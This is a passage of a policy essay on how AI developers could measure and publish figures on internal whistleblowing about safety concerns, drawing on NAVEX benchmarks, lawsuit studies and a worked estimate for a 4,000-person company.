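Another vendor, Safecall (2026), puts the anonymous share at 56%, almost the same as NAVEX's figure. The share depends heavily on how people report. NAVEX's median is 71% for web forms, 50% for hotlines and 3% for all other routes. A company that replaces its hotline with a web form should therefore expect more anonymous reports even if its staff are no more afraid. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that only 13% of the whistleblowers it examined had reported anonymously. Well-documented cases probably overrepresent people who gave their names, so that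 figure is a poor benchmark for a company's own line.

NAVEX's substantiation rate is the share of reports that investigators found wholly or partly correct, excluding reports with too little information to judge. Closing a report as too vague therefore doesn't lower a company's rate, although the report may have been true. The median rate is 50% for named reports and about a third for anonymous ones. One likely reason is that investigators often can't ask anonymous reporters questions. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters return to the system.

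The substantiation rate is also a poor measure for AI safety concerns. OpenAI's review of an AI Safety Concern doesn't have to establish whether anyone broke a rule, so a well-founded concern can end with nothing to substantiate. Counting the concerns that led to a change in a test, safeguard or decision would be more useful.

Closure time has a similar flaw. NAVEX warns that companies often mark a case as closed the day it arrives because they have passed it to another department, even though that department is still investigating. For the loosened biological weapons filter, the relevant measure is the number of days before the company restored the approved settings.

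Investigators substantiated only 16% of retaliation complaints, perhaps because most were unfounded or because a manager's motive is hard to prove. The complaints come only from people who still think the company might help them. Comparing named reporters' later ratings, pay and departures with those of similar colleagues would reveal more about retaliation. AIWI wants companies to publish figures including the share of whistleblowers who have left.

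Any of these numbers becomes less useful once someone's bonus depends on it. Compliance staff with a target for closure time can meet it by closing difficult cases early. A target for substantiation would give them a reason to discourage uncertain reports, which may include the most important ones.

### Whether heavier use goes with fewer lawsuits

NAVEX calls it a positive finding that fewer organisations now receive very few reports. The main support for this interpretation is a study AIWI cites, Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which covers nearly two million reports. Stubben and Welch treated a system as more active if it received more reports and the reports contained more information, and compared activity with the companies' later lawsuits and fines.

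The relationship between use of internal reporting systems and lawsuits was modest. *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, a summary by the business ethics research group Ethical Systems, reports that companies whose use was one standard deviation higher (a common unit for how much companies differ) had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 9.1% less in settlements. For a company with 50 pending lawsuits, that is about two fewer. The relationship was stronger over three years.

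*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) interprets a larger number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early. That is plausible, but the companies that used their reporting systems more were also older and more profitable, which could explain some of the difference in lawsuits and settlements. According to NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, the reports came from NAVEX's own system and dated from 2004 to 2017. The study therefore compares only NAVEX customers and can't show what happens at a company with no reporting system.

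The study also measures outcomes, such as lawsuits and fines, that have little to do with AI safety. If a team skips a test and the model harms nobody, there will usually be no lawsuit or fine, whether or not anyone reported the skipped test. The study is a good reason for a board not to panic when reports increase, but it is much weaker evidence that an active channel would prevent a dangerous release.

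### What AI developers have disclosed

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, METR (2025) asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it, such as the published safety assessment of Claude Opus 4. AIWI later wrote that Anthropic had informally provided information about its system's usage in a review with METR, presumably this one, but AIWI gave no number. Even a clear answer to METR's question would cover only reports about one risk assessment, not the yearly total for RSP noncompliance.

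AIWI considered Anthropic the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring its own reporting system. If Anthropic publishes a count of reports, it should specify which of its three reporting channels the count covers, because staff could report the same weak safeguard through any of them.

OpenAI publishes no figures either, though its Compliance team should have some. Outside assessors could ask for them more directly. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked companies 16 questions about whistleblowing, all about the content of their policies and none about how many reports they had received.

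The evidence from staff is just as limited. Besides the low awareness that AIWI found, its research suggests that some employees expect a report to be useless or even a trap. One respondent to its anonymous survey predicted subtle consequences rather than dismissal. AIWI does not state a sample size for the survey or its interviews.

A staff survey would be a fairly cheap way for a company to check whether its channel works. If 1,000 of its 4,000 staff answered and were typical of the rest, the result would be accurate to within about three percentage points. However, the people who most distrust the company may not answer, which would make the channel look better than it is. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests anonymous surveys and private interviews for staff who hold back from outside reviewers, and adds that they may hold back because everyone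 at the company benefits from a release or a higher valuation. Staff with valuable equity may therefore keep quiet even if they don't fear retaliation.

The survey should ask separately about fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act on a report. In the 30 case studies, each affected somewhere between 40% and 80% of the whistleblowers. Better protection might reassure people who fear retaliation, but those who doubt that anyone would act would need to see that earlier reports had changed something.

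### A developer with 4,000 staff

At the median rate of 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a developer with 4,000 staff would receive 66 reports a year. At the rates found in the middle 80% of NAVEX's organisations, it would receive between 12 and 544. About half of all reports in the data concern workplace conduct, such as harassment and incivility, so the total is a poor indicator of AI safety.

NAVEX has no category for AI safety. The closest is product quality and safety, which includes allegations that a product puts people at risk. It accounts for 0.69% of all reports, or about one report every two years at this developer. The median organisation's share is 1.85%, which would mean slightly more than one a year. That median seems to leave out organisations with no such reports, since insider trading has a median of 0.61% but makes up only 0.03% of all reports.

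The true number could be much higher, because staff at a frontier developer think about safety far more than supermarket staff do and OpenAI explicitly invites such reports, so the table includes a case with ten times the median share. The table treats reports as arriving independently at a steady rate, so the chance of receiving none in a year is e^−λ, where λ is the expected number.

| Safety reports as a share of all reports | Expected per year | Chance of none in a year | Chance of none in three years |
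|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69% | 0.46 | 63% | 25% |
| 1.85% | 1.2 | 29% | 3% |
| 18.5% | 12 | Under 0.001% | Practically none |

In the second row, if a controversial dismissal makes half of the people who would have reported too frightened to do so, the expected number of reports falls to 0.6 and the chance of a year with no reports rises from 29% to 54%. If a board initially thought there was a 50% chance that staff were frightened, one year without reports should raise that probability to only about 65%.

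Even 12 reports a year would be too few to support much analysis. If the long-run average stayed at 12, the yearly count would still fall anywhere from 6 to 19 in about 19 years out of 20, so a drop from 15 to 9 could easily be due to chance. If investigators confirmed five of the 12, the confirmation rate would be 42%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 19% and 68%.

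### What a company could publish safely

Publishing small numbers can also expose the people who made the reports. Suppose the developer announces that it received and substantiated one anonymous AI safety report in the second quarter. The person who loosened the filter may have assumed that an ordinary incident ticket led to the reset. Now he knows that somebody reported it, and only a few colleagues could have known enough to do so.

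A company could publish most of what outsiders need without this risk:

- the yearly total for all subjects, with the number of staff and a list of the channels it counted;
- the share of all reports that it acknowledged and updated on time;
- a band such as "fewer than ten" for AI safety reports, with an exact figure only for several years together;
- safety problems it corrected, in one list that mixes those from reports with those from audits and incident tickets;
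- survey results on awareness and trust, for groups of at least 50 people.

Readers may still be able to work out the exact number behind a band. If the company publishes a total of 66 and exact figures for every other category that add up to 65, the banded figure must be 1, so the company would have to give a second category as a band too. The same problem arises if it publishes a figure for nine months and then one for the full year, because readers can subtract to get the last three months. A band that starts at zero also keeps executives from boasting that nobody reported anything.

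Bands hide information the public has reason to want, such as whether the company dismissed every safety report it received. An outside reviewer could read all the files, including those investigators closed as too vague, and publish a judgment on whether the company followed its policy and fixed what it confirmed. The reviewer could also use dummy reports filed to test anonymity to measure how quickly the company responds, even in a year when no one else used the channel.
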